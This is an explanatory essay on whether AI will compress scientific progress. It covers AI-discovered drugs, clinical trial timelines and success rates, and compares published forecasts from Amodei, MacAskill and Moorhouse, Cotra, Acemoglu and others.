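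The last patient's treatment accounts for 12 of those months. If recruitment takes up the other 25, the average center will find one suitable patient every three to four months. Across the industry, recruitment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. More centers could recruit in parallel if there are enough patients and staff. AI might help find patients, but it did not save time in a randomized test described in Heffernan's December 2026 market commentary, *AI is finding drugs faster*. Research staff who used a language model to check 355 patient charts were more accurate (76.5% against 71.1%) but took about as long per chart (37.4 minutes against 37.8).

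Side effects add a separate requirement. If none of $n$ people in a trial has a certain side effect, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 people, that is 1 in 100, and with 3,000 it is 1 in 1,000. Recruiting more people helps find rare side effects, but not ones that take years to appear.

Drugs also wait between trials while companies analyze results, find money and prepare the next phase. These gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Biology doesn't set their length, so they are probably where AI could shorten clinical development soonest. Better organization can also save time. Capable, a startup Blekhman describes, says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. To do this, it built its own animal facility, had its protocols approved in advance and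 kept veterinarians on standby.

### What AI has shortened

Rentosertib is also the best-known example of AI in drug discovery. Software from Insilico Medicine identified the target, a protein called TNIK, and generated the molecule. The company took about 18 months to go from the target to a preclinical candidate, the molecule chosen for the formal animal tests that precede human trials.

How much time this saved depends on the baseline. Hebenstreit and colleagues compare the 18 months with at least five to six years, which gives a speed-up factor of 3.3 to 4. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, puts the traditional time at three to four years, which gives a factor of 2 to 2.7. Insilico Medicine (2026) itself claims no greater speed-up than that for its projects in general, which it says take 12 to 18 months compared with a traditional 2.5 to 4 years. The longest baseline, five to six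 years, is close to the 5.5 years in the table for discovery and animal testing together. If it includes the formal animal tests, which come after the choice of a candidate, the lower factors are fairer.

Even the most generous comparison does much less for the whole pipeline. Take a drug that needs 12 years, 5 of them before trials. Cutting those 5 years to 1.5 saves 3.5 years:

$$S = \frac{12}{12 - 3.5} \approx 1.4$$

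With the longer times in the table, cutting discovery from 4.5 years to 1.5 shortens the total from 16 years to 13, a factor of 1.2. If discovery and animal testing took no time at all, the factor would be only 1.5.

In an earlier trial, a Phase IIa study published in June 2025, 71 patients took one of three doses of rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 ml in those on the placebo. This is encouraging, since existing drugs only slow the decline. But each of the four groups had only about 18 patients, and the trial was designed mainly to test safety. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico then skipped the larger Phase II trial that would normally come next. That saves time, but no one will know until Phase III whether the early result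 was luck. One of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after Phase III starts if all goes well, so in 2029 or 2030.

### How far the other drugs have got

Whether regulators have approved an AI-discovered drug depends on what counts as one. In November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI listed none approved by the FDA, the American drug regulator. Yet in September, the FDA had approved lirafugratinib, a cancer drug from a company whose design platform combines laboratory experiments with machine learning. The same month, China conditionally approved Mprosevir, a Covid-19 drug. According to Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*, chemists used other methods to reduce 49 billion compounds to just over 100, and an AI model then cut these to nine within days. Six of the nine worked well in the laboratory. The developers took three and a half years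 from finding the candidate to finishing the trials. Some of that speed must be due to the disease, because a mild case of Covid-19 lasts only days or weeks.

The next decision should come in the first quarter of 2027, when the FDA rules on zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda tested on nearly 3,000 patients. The drug's discoverers used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but their head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug". Rentosertib is a much clearer case of an AI-discovered drug, because both its target and its molecule came from AI.

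Several other candidates have failed. In May 2025, the company Recursion dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain because patients' long-term results looked no different from the natural course of the disease. Schrödinger stopped developing a leukemia drug that may have contributed to two deaths. PharmaVoice reports that a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond Phase I.

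Across all such drugs, the pattern is better results in Phase I and unclear ones in Phase II. The last column multiplies the two rates:

| Group | Phase I | Phase II | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs, 2014–2023 | 47% | 28% | 13% |
| 129 AI-enabled drugs, to March 2026 | 77.8% | 19.5% | 15% |
| AI-enabled drugs at small companies | 75% | Same as their peers | 21%, if the peers' rate is 28% |
| AI-discovered drugs, 2024 analysis | 80–90% | About 40% | 32–36% |

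The second row is from a census in *Cancer Treatment Reviews*, which Heffernan cites, and the last is from Boston Consulting Group. The figures for small companies are from Roland (2026), *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports an estimate that 45% of AI companies' Phase II projects advance, compared with 29% for the industry. But that estimate seems to rest on only 46 projects, about half of them still running. In a separate count, which IntuitionLabs cites, only 8 of 117 AI-enabled drugs had completed Phase II. There are still too few results to tell whether AI improves the odds of success in Phase II.

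*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation for the pattern. Phase I mostly tests whether a molecule behaves well in the body, and AI is good at designing molecules that do. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports a less flattering explanation from Bender and colleagues, who object that most AI projects work on familiar targets with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

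### Why failures matter more than speed

At the industry's success rates, and with one trial per phase, companies have to run 24 trials for each drug they get approved:

$$\frac{1}{0.47 \times 0.28 \times 0.55 \times 0.92} + \frac{1}{0.28 \times 0.55 \times 0.92} + \frac{1}{0.55 \times 0.92} \approx 15 + 7 + 2$$

The three terms are the numbers of trials in Phases I, II and III. Only three of the 24 trials test the drug that succeeds. The other 21 account for a somewhat smaller share of the money than of the trials, about 75% according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, presumably because many drugs fail in small, cheap trials.

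If AI doubled the success rate in Phase II to 56%, companies would need 13 trials per approved drug, so the same number of trials would produce almost twice as many drugs. Raising the Phase I rate to 75%, about what AI-enabled drugs achieve, would reduce the number only to 18, and the trials saved would all be in Phase I, where trials are smallest.

The difference affects how long patients wait. If one new drug for a disease enters trials each year, and each has an independent 6.7% chance of approval, it takes about 15 years on average for a drug that will succeed to enter trials. Doubling the chance of approval shortens this wait by about 7.5 years, while discovering every drug 3.5 years sooner shortens it by 3.5. In practice, drugs for the same disease often share a target and fail together, which makes the wait longer and a better choice of targets more valuable. Faster discovery could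 also put more drugs into trials each year, but somebody would have to pay for the additional trials.

### Eight months for a vaccine

The fastest recent trials were fast because of organization and money, not AI. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* examined ten years of European registrations and found a median clinical development time of 7.3 years. The Covid-19 vaccines from BioNTech/Pfizer and Janssen completed it in eight months, about one eleventh of the median.

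Pfizer and BioNTech combined all three phases in a single trial, so they did not have to stop after each result to plan a new trial. Governments ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anybody knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators began reviewing the data before the trials ended. The eight months do not include years of earlier research on related coronaviruses and on the vaccine technologies.

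The virus itself was also spreading quickly. A vaccine trial can end once enough volunteers have fallen ill to compare the two groups. If it needs $N$ cases in a placebo group of $n$ people, and a share $r$ of them falls ill each month, the wait in months is

$$t = \frac{N}{n\,r}$$

Among 20,000 people, 160 cases take two months to accumulate if 0.4% fall ill each month, but 20 months if the disease is ten times rarer. Large numbers of volunteers also shortened the wait. Pfizer's trial had about 44,000, and its final analysis counted 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 among the vaccinated. Even so, the rare clotting disorder linked to Janssen's vaccine was identified only after millions of people had received it.

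Companies could overlap phases for other drugs too, but it would be expensive. Of 100 drugs that enter Phase II, 28 now continue to Phase III. Starting both phases at once would mean running 100 Phase III trials instead of 28, and 72 of them would test drugs that Phase II was about to rule out. In a pandemic, avoiding delay is worth that expense, but few companies would do it for psoriasis. If AI could raise the Phase II success rate to 80%, overlapping would require only a quarter more Phase III trials, so better choices of drugs could eventually save time as well as money.

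Money can speed up trials for slow diseases only so far. If doctors could recruit all 320 patients for the rentosertib trial on the first day, the results would come after about 12 months instead of 37, but more money could not shorten the year of treatment. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia may take much longer, because healthy volunteers take years to develop symptoms.

### Measuring something sooner

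As in tests on aging mice, only an early measurement that predicts the outcome could shorten this wait. If lung capacity at 12 weeks reliably predicted lung capacity at 52 weeks, rentosertib's Phase III trial could end 40 weeks sooner.

Regulators already accept some such substitutes, called surrogate endpoints. The FDA approved lirafugratinib because the cancer responded in 46% of the 116 patients in a trial with no comparison group. It did not wait to see whether they lived longer. The FDA's program for approvals based on surrogate endpoints is called accelerated approval. Drugs in the program complete clinical development about three years faster than other drugs, though the two groups may differ in other ways too.

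Biomarkers can also show which patients a drug is likely to help. If a drug works in only half of patients, its average effect is half as large in a trial that takes everyone as in a trial of only those it helps. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the trial that takes everyone needs about four times as many. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found that cancer drugs developed for selected patients spent a median of 58.8 months in clinical development, compared with 93.5 for the rest. Approval then took about six months for both groups.

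A third use is to check early whether a drug is doing what its designers intended. At Pfizer, Phase II success rose from 19% to 53% with such checks, according to *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials*. Pfizer may also have changed which drugs it tested, so biomarkers may not account for all of the improvement, but even half of it would be worth more than making drug discovery instant.

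The objection is that a predictor can mislead until trials have checked it against the real outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but when researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo, patients who took the drugs were more than twice as likely to die.

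A predictor can shorten trials only after it has been validated. If doctors can measure the predictor after one year but the real outcome takes five, the first trial still needs five years, but later trials of similar drugs could each be four years shorter. AI could bring these savings forward by searching the records of finished trials, which contain both the early measurements and the eventual outcomes. This works best for new drugs that resemble old ones. A drug that acts on a target nobody has tried before, as rentosertib does, may change the predictor without changing the disease, or change the disease without changing the predictor, and old records can't rule out either possibility.

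## Forecasts of how far AI will compress science

Forecasts of how much AI will speed up science range from a factor of several hundred to no speed-up. They are hard to compare because they concern different sciences and most cover only the period after some future kind of AI exists.

### Eight forecasts

In the best-known forecast, the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic head Dario Amodei predicts that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. In February 2026, Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science division, spoke of doing the next 25 years of science in five, according to *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5* (Buntz, 2026). Agrawal and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that designing a drug takes ten years on average and might come down to months or even weeks.

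Some people outside the AI companies predict at least as much progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a century of technological progress within a decade. Ajeya Cotra, now at the AI evaluator METR, said on the podcast of the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours that there is a pretty good chance of 10,000 years' worth of progress by 2050. Noah Smith, who writes about economics on the blog Noahpinion, argued in October 2026 that the next few decades will probably be a golden age of discovery.

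Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, thinks AI is unlikely to change science greatly within ten years. He therefore leaves such a change out of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first released in 2024), which estimates AI's effect on the economy over that period. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who describe AI as a "normal technology", think it could even slow science down.

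| Forecaster | Made | Which science | Condition | Implied speed-up factor | Can be checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2025–26 | Technology as a whole | AI beats every expert at computer work, then gets robots | About 400 | 2050 |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Biology and medicine | "Powerful AI" exists | 5 to 20 | 2032–2038, if it arrives in 2027 or 2028 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | March 2025 | Technology as a whole | AI does as much research as all people together | 10 or more | 2055, if that happens within 20 years |
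| Hassabis | 2025 | Drug design | None given | 10 or more | No date |
| Weil | February 2026 | Science in general | AI "can truly accelerate science" | 5 | 2030 |
| Smith | October 2026 | Science in general | Civilization survives | About 10 for theory, otherwise not stated | "Next few decades" |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Science in general | None | About 1 | 2034 |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | July 2025 | Science in general | Science keeps rewarding the number of papers | Possibly below 1 | No date |

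Each factor is the number of years of ordinary progress divided by the number of years the forecaster expects that progress to take with AI. Amodei's forecast ranges from 50 years of progress in 10 years, a factor of 5, to 100 years in 5, a factor of 20.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei's forecast counts time from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, runs in millions of copies, and thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and tell people which experiments to run. Amodei therefore compares it to a biologist in charge of a laboratory rather than to a program for analyzing data.

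His main argument concerns major discoveries in biology, which are usually new ways to measure or alter living things. He estimates that there is about one a year and that they drive more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many also came later than necessary. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria contain CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Since most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, researchers could work on many at once.

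CRISPR is good evidence that a missing idea can delay a field for decades. But a list of famous discoveries leaves out the ideas that looked just as promising, also took up laboratory time, and failed. AI would have to choose ideas better, as well as produce more of them, to make successes come ten times as often.

Amodei's essay lists five things that limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. His example of missing data is particle physics, which already has plenty of theories. He suspects that superintelligent physicists would mainly help by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. LIGO was in the same position, so the tenfold figure for biology gives little reason to expect a tenfold speed-up for the next observatory.

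Amodei is very skeptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10. The average pace would be about the same. The two views are compatible if the unavoidable experiments cause a fixed delay $D$, while everything else goes $r$ times as fast:

$$T = D + \frac{N}{r}$$

With a delay of 5 years and everything else 200 times faster, 100 years of progress ($N$) takes 5.5 years and 1,000 years takes 10. The weak point is the assumption that the delay stays the same, because 1,000 years of discoveries should contain much longer chains in which each step needs the result of the last.

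He expects clinical trials to get shorter because better drugs are easier to test. He argues that most trials are large because most drugs barely work. Covid-19 vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months, and he thinks a year from start to finish is realistic for drugs that work as well. He is right that such drugs can be tested on fewer patients, but a large effect does not always appear quickly. The rentosertib trial treats each patient for a year, however well the pill works.

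Some of Amodei's predictions go beyond a compressed century. He thinks AI could cut deaths from cancer by 95% or more, and notes that the death rate has been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, it would fall by 87% in a century and take almost 150 years to fall by 95%. He also suggests that the human lifespan could double to 150. Nobody could confirm that within a decade, since a person aged 75 in 2038 would not turn 150 until 2113. Amodei acknowledges this difficulty and says that researchers may most need reliable biomarkers of aging.

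Amodei has since widened the forecast to include economic progress. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a sequel, he writes of a century of "scientific and economic progress" in a decade. He repeats his earlier suggestion that the economy could grow by 10 to 20% a year. Ten years of such growth would equal 48 to 92 years of growth at the usual 2%, slightly less than a century even at the top of his range.

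Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has slipped a little. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he thought it could be one to two years away. He adds that many of its effects on society may take a few years longer.

It is debatable whether the period Amodei's forecast covers has started, so nobody can say in which year the forecast will have failed. AI has proved some of the most famous open theorems, which is one of the abilities he listed. But his definition also includes tasks that last weeks, and METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models complete half of tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

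### Weil's five years, and who sells AI

Weil gave less of an argument for his forecast. He said at a company conference that if AI can truly accelerate science, people in 2030 will have the science and technology of 2050. His evidence was a series of Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 had helped solve in January. Buntz counts 11 solved with some AI involvement since Christmas, but Terence Tao called them the "lowest hanging fruit", with simple proofs that use standard techniques. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on competition mathematics and 25% on open-ended research problems.

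The results later in 2026 were far more impressive, so the weakness Tao pointed out no longer applies to mathematics. But Weil also used mathematics as evidence for all of science, and that larger weakness remains. Buntz mentions that laboratories keep their records in separate systems, so even when an AI has drafted a proposal, somebody still has to know where the samples are.

Amodei, Weil and Hassabis all work for companies that sell AI, which is a good reason to discount their forecasts somewhat. Agrawal and colleagues point out that company heads may be sincere but too optimistic, and that optimism also helps them raise money. Amodei writes that Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI partly because AI companies that talk about them can sound like propagandists. But commercial interest doesn't explain why Cotra, MacAskill and Moorhouse, who do not sell AI, expect as much compression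 or more.

### The calculation behind a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the most explicit calculation, which starts with how fast the supply of AI researchers could grow. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Together, these would allow 25 times as many AI researchers each year, an increase of 2,400%. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, so they say AI research effort grows 600 times faster.

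That ratio means little while AI does only a small part of the world's research, so the calculation begins when AI does as much research as all of the roughly ten million human researchers combined. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to reach that point within two decades and could reach it well within one.

They then work out how much research a century of progress requires. They use a more cautious version of the knowledge production function:

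$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha\, S^{0.75} A^{-2.4}$$

As before, $A$ is the level of technology and $S$ is research effort. The exponent 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, so doubling their number makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast. The exponent −2.4 makes progress harder as technology advances. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology eventually grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

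To make progress ten times as fast, research effort first has to rise by a factor of $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5. To keep up that pace for ten years while ideas get harder to find, it then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%:

$$21.5 \times 1.4^{10} \approx 620$$

If effort grows steadily instead of jumping at the start, it has to roughly double every year, which makes about 1,000-fold in a decade.

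MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this requirement with the research effort AI might supply. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten millionfold in a decade. They calculate that this is enough for over 300 years of progress. In their aggressive scenario, AI also improves its own software, and the factor is 100 trillion. Even the conservative scenario exceeds the requirement by so much that large errors in the growth rates would hardly matter, provided research needs only thinking.

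### What the calculation does with laboratories

MacAskill and Moorhouse know that it is not. To allow for equipment and physical work, they split research effort into cognitive work $C$ and physical inputs $P$:

$$S = C^{0.7} P^{0.3}$$

The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes to labor. If the physical inputs do not grow, cognitive work has to increase about 7,400-fold instead of 620-fold. The paper rounds this up to 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the increase in the conservative scenario.

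But the formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. In the terms of the weak-link models, its elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, the lowest value at which there is no ceiling. The next table keeps MacAskill and Moorhouse's other numbers and changes only the elasticity. It assumes that laboratories stay as they are. For the elasticities below 1, it also makes AI infinitely good at cognitive work from the first day:

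| Elasticity | Highest possible research effort, today = 1 | Years of ordinary progress in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 37 | 57 |
| 1 | No limit | About 170 in the conservative scenario |

With the elasticity of 0.5 that Benjamin Jones uses for research, the forecast of a century of scientific progress in a decade falls to less than two decades of progress. The forecast depends much more on this elasticity than on how fast AI improves.

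MacAskill and Moorhouse give three other reasons why physical limits should not prevent a century of progress in a decade. The first is that overall progress is an average over all fields, so it could reach that pace even if medicine and particle physics stood still, provided mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced enough. If so, their forecast could come true even if the next gravitational-wave observatory takes as long as LIGO did.

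The second argument is that AI would get more out of each experiment. If equipment is scarce, it would be worth doing the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking to plan how best to use it. AI could also reexamine old data and replace some experiments with simulations. The third argument is that developers can train AI to do science, which people did not evolve to do. An AI could become an expert in many fields and work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes an estimate of how many experiments AI could avoid.

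MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the equipment to multiply. Once robots can do most physical work, factories could build more robots and factories. The two think industrial output could then double every few years or even months. The doubling time is crucial because, with an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited thinking, a 620-fold increase in research effort requires about 190 times as much equipment, which means doubling it every 16 months for ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse say new power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, not counting permits.

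A footnote contains what may be the best objection to their forecast. The economist Phil Trammell pointed out that a growing population of AI researchers would do the parallel tasks first, until almost nothing remained except experiments that have to follow one another. One way to model this is to let the pace of progress grow with the logarithm of research effort:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta \ln S$$

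In this model, multiplying research effort by ten million makes progress only about 13 times as fast. That is still more than tenfold, but the figure doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case "no longer seems clear" on this assumption. Most of LIGO's tuning was serial work.

### Starships within a year or two

Cotra expects that in the early 2030s an AI will be better than the best human experts at anything a person can do on a computer. It could direct people to build robots for it, and within perhaps a year or two, AI systems might control enough machines to mine materials, run chip factories and make more of themselves. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, she predicts that a year or two after superhuman AI agents start inventing technologies, they will likely develop spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light, or machines that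 build things molecule by molecule.

A passenger ship would be hard to test in that time. If it accelerated at a rate that feels like Earth's gravity, it would take a year to reach about 72% of the speed of light. A small probe could accelerate much harder, so this doesn't rule out the forecast. But the example shows why each technology needs its own analysis, as Epoch AI proposes.

Cotra traces the disagreement to two ways of reading economic history. Skeptics look at the last 100 to 150 years, in which the richest economies grew by about 2% a year. Electricity, radio and computers all arrived without raising that rate, so skeptics expect AI to keep growth going but not multiply it. People who expect explosive growth look at the last 10,000 years. Growth was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, a rate at which an economy takes almost 700 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2%. In their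 view, growth accelerated because more people had more ideas, which led to more food and so more people. AI systems and robots that make more of themselves could start a similar loop.

The interviewer said serious estimates of AI's effect on growth range from 0.3 percentage points to more than 1,000% a year. Skeptics doubt the high estimates because they have heard many predictions of revolutions that never showed up in the statistics. Their opponents argue that the bottlenecks people name might keep growth below 1,000% a year but don't explain why it would stay at 2%.

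The older history is weak evidence because nobody measured output in 3000 BC. The recent history is much better measured, but none of its inventions could do a researcher's whole job, so Cotra's case depends on the robots. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra considers it plausible that within 5 to 10 years AI systems could survive and multiply without people. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee replies that this might never happen. They disagree about how soon robots will be good enough and how much depends on tacit knowledge, which workers have but have never written down.

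### Why others expect little

Acemoglu forecasts very small gains from AI. Agrawal and colleagues quote his estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.55% and total output by at most 0.90% over the next ten years. According to MIT Sloan, he estimated that companies would find it profitable to use AI for only about 5% of tasks in that time.

These figures are hardly relevant to forecasts like Amodei's, although people sometimes cite them as counterevidence. Acemoglu calculated the effect of AI doing existing tasks more cheaply. He left out the effect of faster science because he thought large advances of this sort were unlikely within ten years.

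His tone has changed more than his conclusion. The Logic's *Any huge productivity boom from AI will take longer than tech expects*, whose title states his view of the economy, reports that he called AI's progress "spell-binding" in spring 2026. In a May interview, reprinted by CuencaHighLife as *Nobel prize winning economist remains skeptical that AI will replace human workers*, he said that many jobs will survive if AI agents can't switch between tasks as fluidly as people do. The same condition matters for research, because researchers switch between reading, calculating, negotiating and repairing things.

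Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts in *Could AI slow science?* start from the production-progress paradox, but part of their case does not depend on it. They argue that scientists already make too many mistakes with software, and that AI is easier to use than to check. Even before chatbots became common, errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A review of over 400 papers that used AI to diagnose Covid-19 found none that was clinically useful. Such errors are also hard for other researchers to find. Authors promised to share their data and code in 1,800 biomedical papers, but 93% did not.

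These are good reasons to expect many wrong results, but most of them concern people who misused older tools. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that AI could also find errors and reproduce published work, and they do not consider a slowdown inevitable. They want journals and funders to reward checking, and following that advice may prevent the slowdown they forecast.

Smith draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that the most talented people became scientists first, so each expansion of the research workforce lowered its average ability. He cites an estimate that this effect has reduced the average ability of American researchers by 37 to 53%. AI researchers can be copied without getting worse. If this is right, MacAskill and Moorhouse's exponent of 0.75 should be closer to 1. With an exponent of 1, progress at ten times the pace would initially need 10 times the research effort,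 instead of 21.5 times.

Smith also expects AI to eliminate the delay between an experiment and the theory that explains it, or at least shorten it tenfold. His examples suggest this would often save little time. Max Planck needed a couple of years to explain how hot objects glow once physicists had measured it, and James Watson and Francis Crick needed about a year to work out the shape of DNA once they had the data. The full quantum theory took decades longer, so some fields would gain much more. Gravitational waves involved no such delay, because the theory came first.

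Smith's third argument is that AI can read everything. OpenAI had thousands of agents go through published papers and data on how switching off genes affects cells in the mouse brain, and estimated that the same work would have taken people months to a year. The agents produced leads for research on brain diseases, but researchers still have to test these leads in a laboratory. Much of Smith's evidence comes from announcements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He gives no overall speed-up factor, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

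### What the polls asked

The Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Wilkins (2026), in *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI Never*, reports that economists increasingly allow for extreme disruption from AI but do not consider it inevitable. This shift in opinion concerns jobs and growth, and gives little indication of how soon anyone will make a particular discovery.

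The forecasting website Metaculus asks, "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" A system must pass several tests to count, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person. In February 2025, the typical answer was mid-2030. This helps estimate when the condition in forecasts like Amodei's might be met, but not what would happen afterward.

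Cotra describes a small poll that shows how much forecasts depend on wording. At a conference in New York, a moderator asked about ten panelists whether AI would probably be able to do "everything humans can do" by 2030, and seven or eight raised their hands. Eight panelists also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked how both could be true, several switched to a much weaker definition and said that such AI more or less existed already.

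Hebenstreit and colleagues asked about the speed of research itself, but surveyed only eight people. A useful larger survey would ask scientists when they expect a specific result, such as the first signal from a particular observatory, and how a given kind of AI would change their answer.

### Ideas, results and products

More than one of the forecasts could be right, because the forecasters count different things as progress. Smith mostly writes about ideas and explanations. Kapoor and Narayanan care about understanding, which thousands of correct predictions may not provide. Amodei counts cures that people actually receive, so his forecast includes trials, approval and manufacturing.

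MacAskill and Moorhouse describe scientific ideas and inventions, but their formula measures technology by the productivity of the whole economy. A century of progress means productivity rises about 3.5-fold, and a discovery contributes only after companies have built and sold something based on it. A decade that produced a century's worth of theorems but hardly any new factories would not count as a century of progress by this measure, though many people would consider it an exceptional decade for science.

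At LIGO, 43 years passed between the workable idea and the confirmed result. If an AI had produced Weiss's study ten years earlier, the result would have come sooner only if someone had also funded the prototypes sooner.

The forecasters also differ on whether institutions will speed up. Amodei expects AI to help improve the trial system over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more worried that institutions will fall behind. As an example of a rigid schedule, they cite the FDA's meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, held almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give 15 days' public notice. If science moved ten times as fast, a one-month wait would delay as much progress as a ten-month wait does now.

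### What mathematics has already tested

In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted that mathematics and computer science would speed up more than particle physics or drug development, and so far they have been right about the order. It will take much longer to find out whether they are right about how much technology as a whole will speed up.

The fivefold speed-up Weil spoke of looks plausible for mathematics. In one trial in May 2026, Google DeepMind's agent solved a share of the Erdős problems that would have taken about four years at the rate mathematicians used to solve famous conjectures, and models have improved since. But this rough comparison counts only proofs. If progress means proofs that mathematicians understand and can use, the speed-up is smaller, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect.

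Acemoglu's assumption has proved the least accurate. He thought AI was unlikely to change the process of science on a large scale within ten years, but it did so in mathematics in about two. That doesn't refute his estimate for the economy, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds almost nothing to economic output.

One new forecast will be much easier to check than the others. According to a headline in the magazine that published Buntz's article, OpenAI head Sam Altman is betting that the company could repeat its $10 million Navier–Stokes proof for a hundredth of the cost by September 2027.
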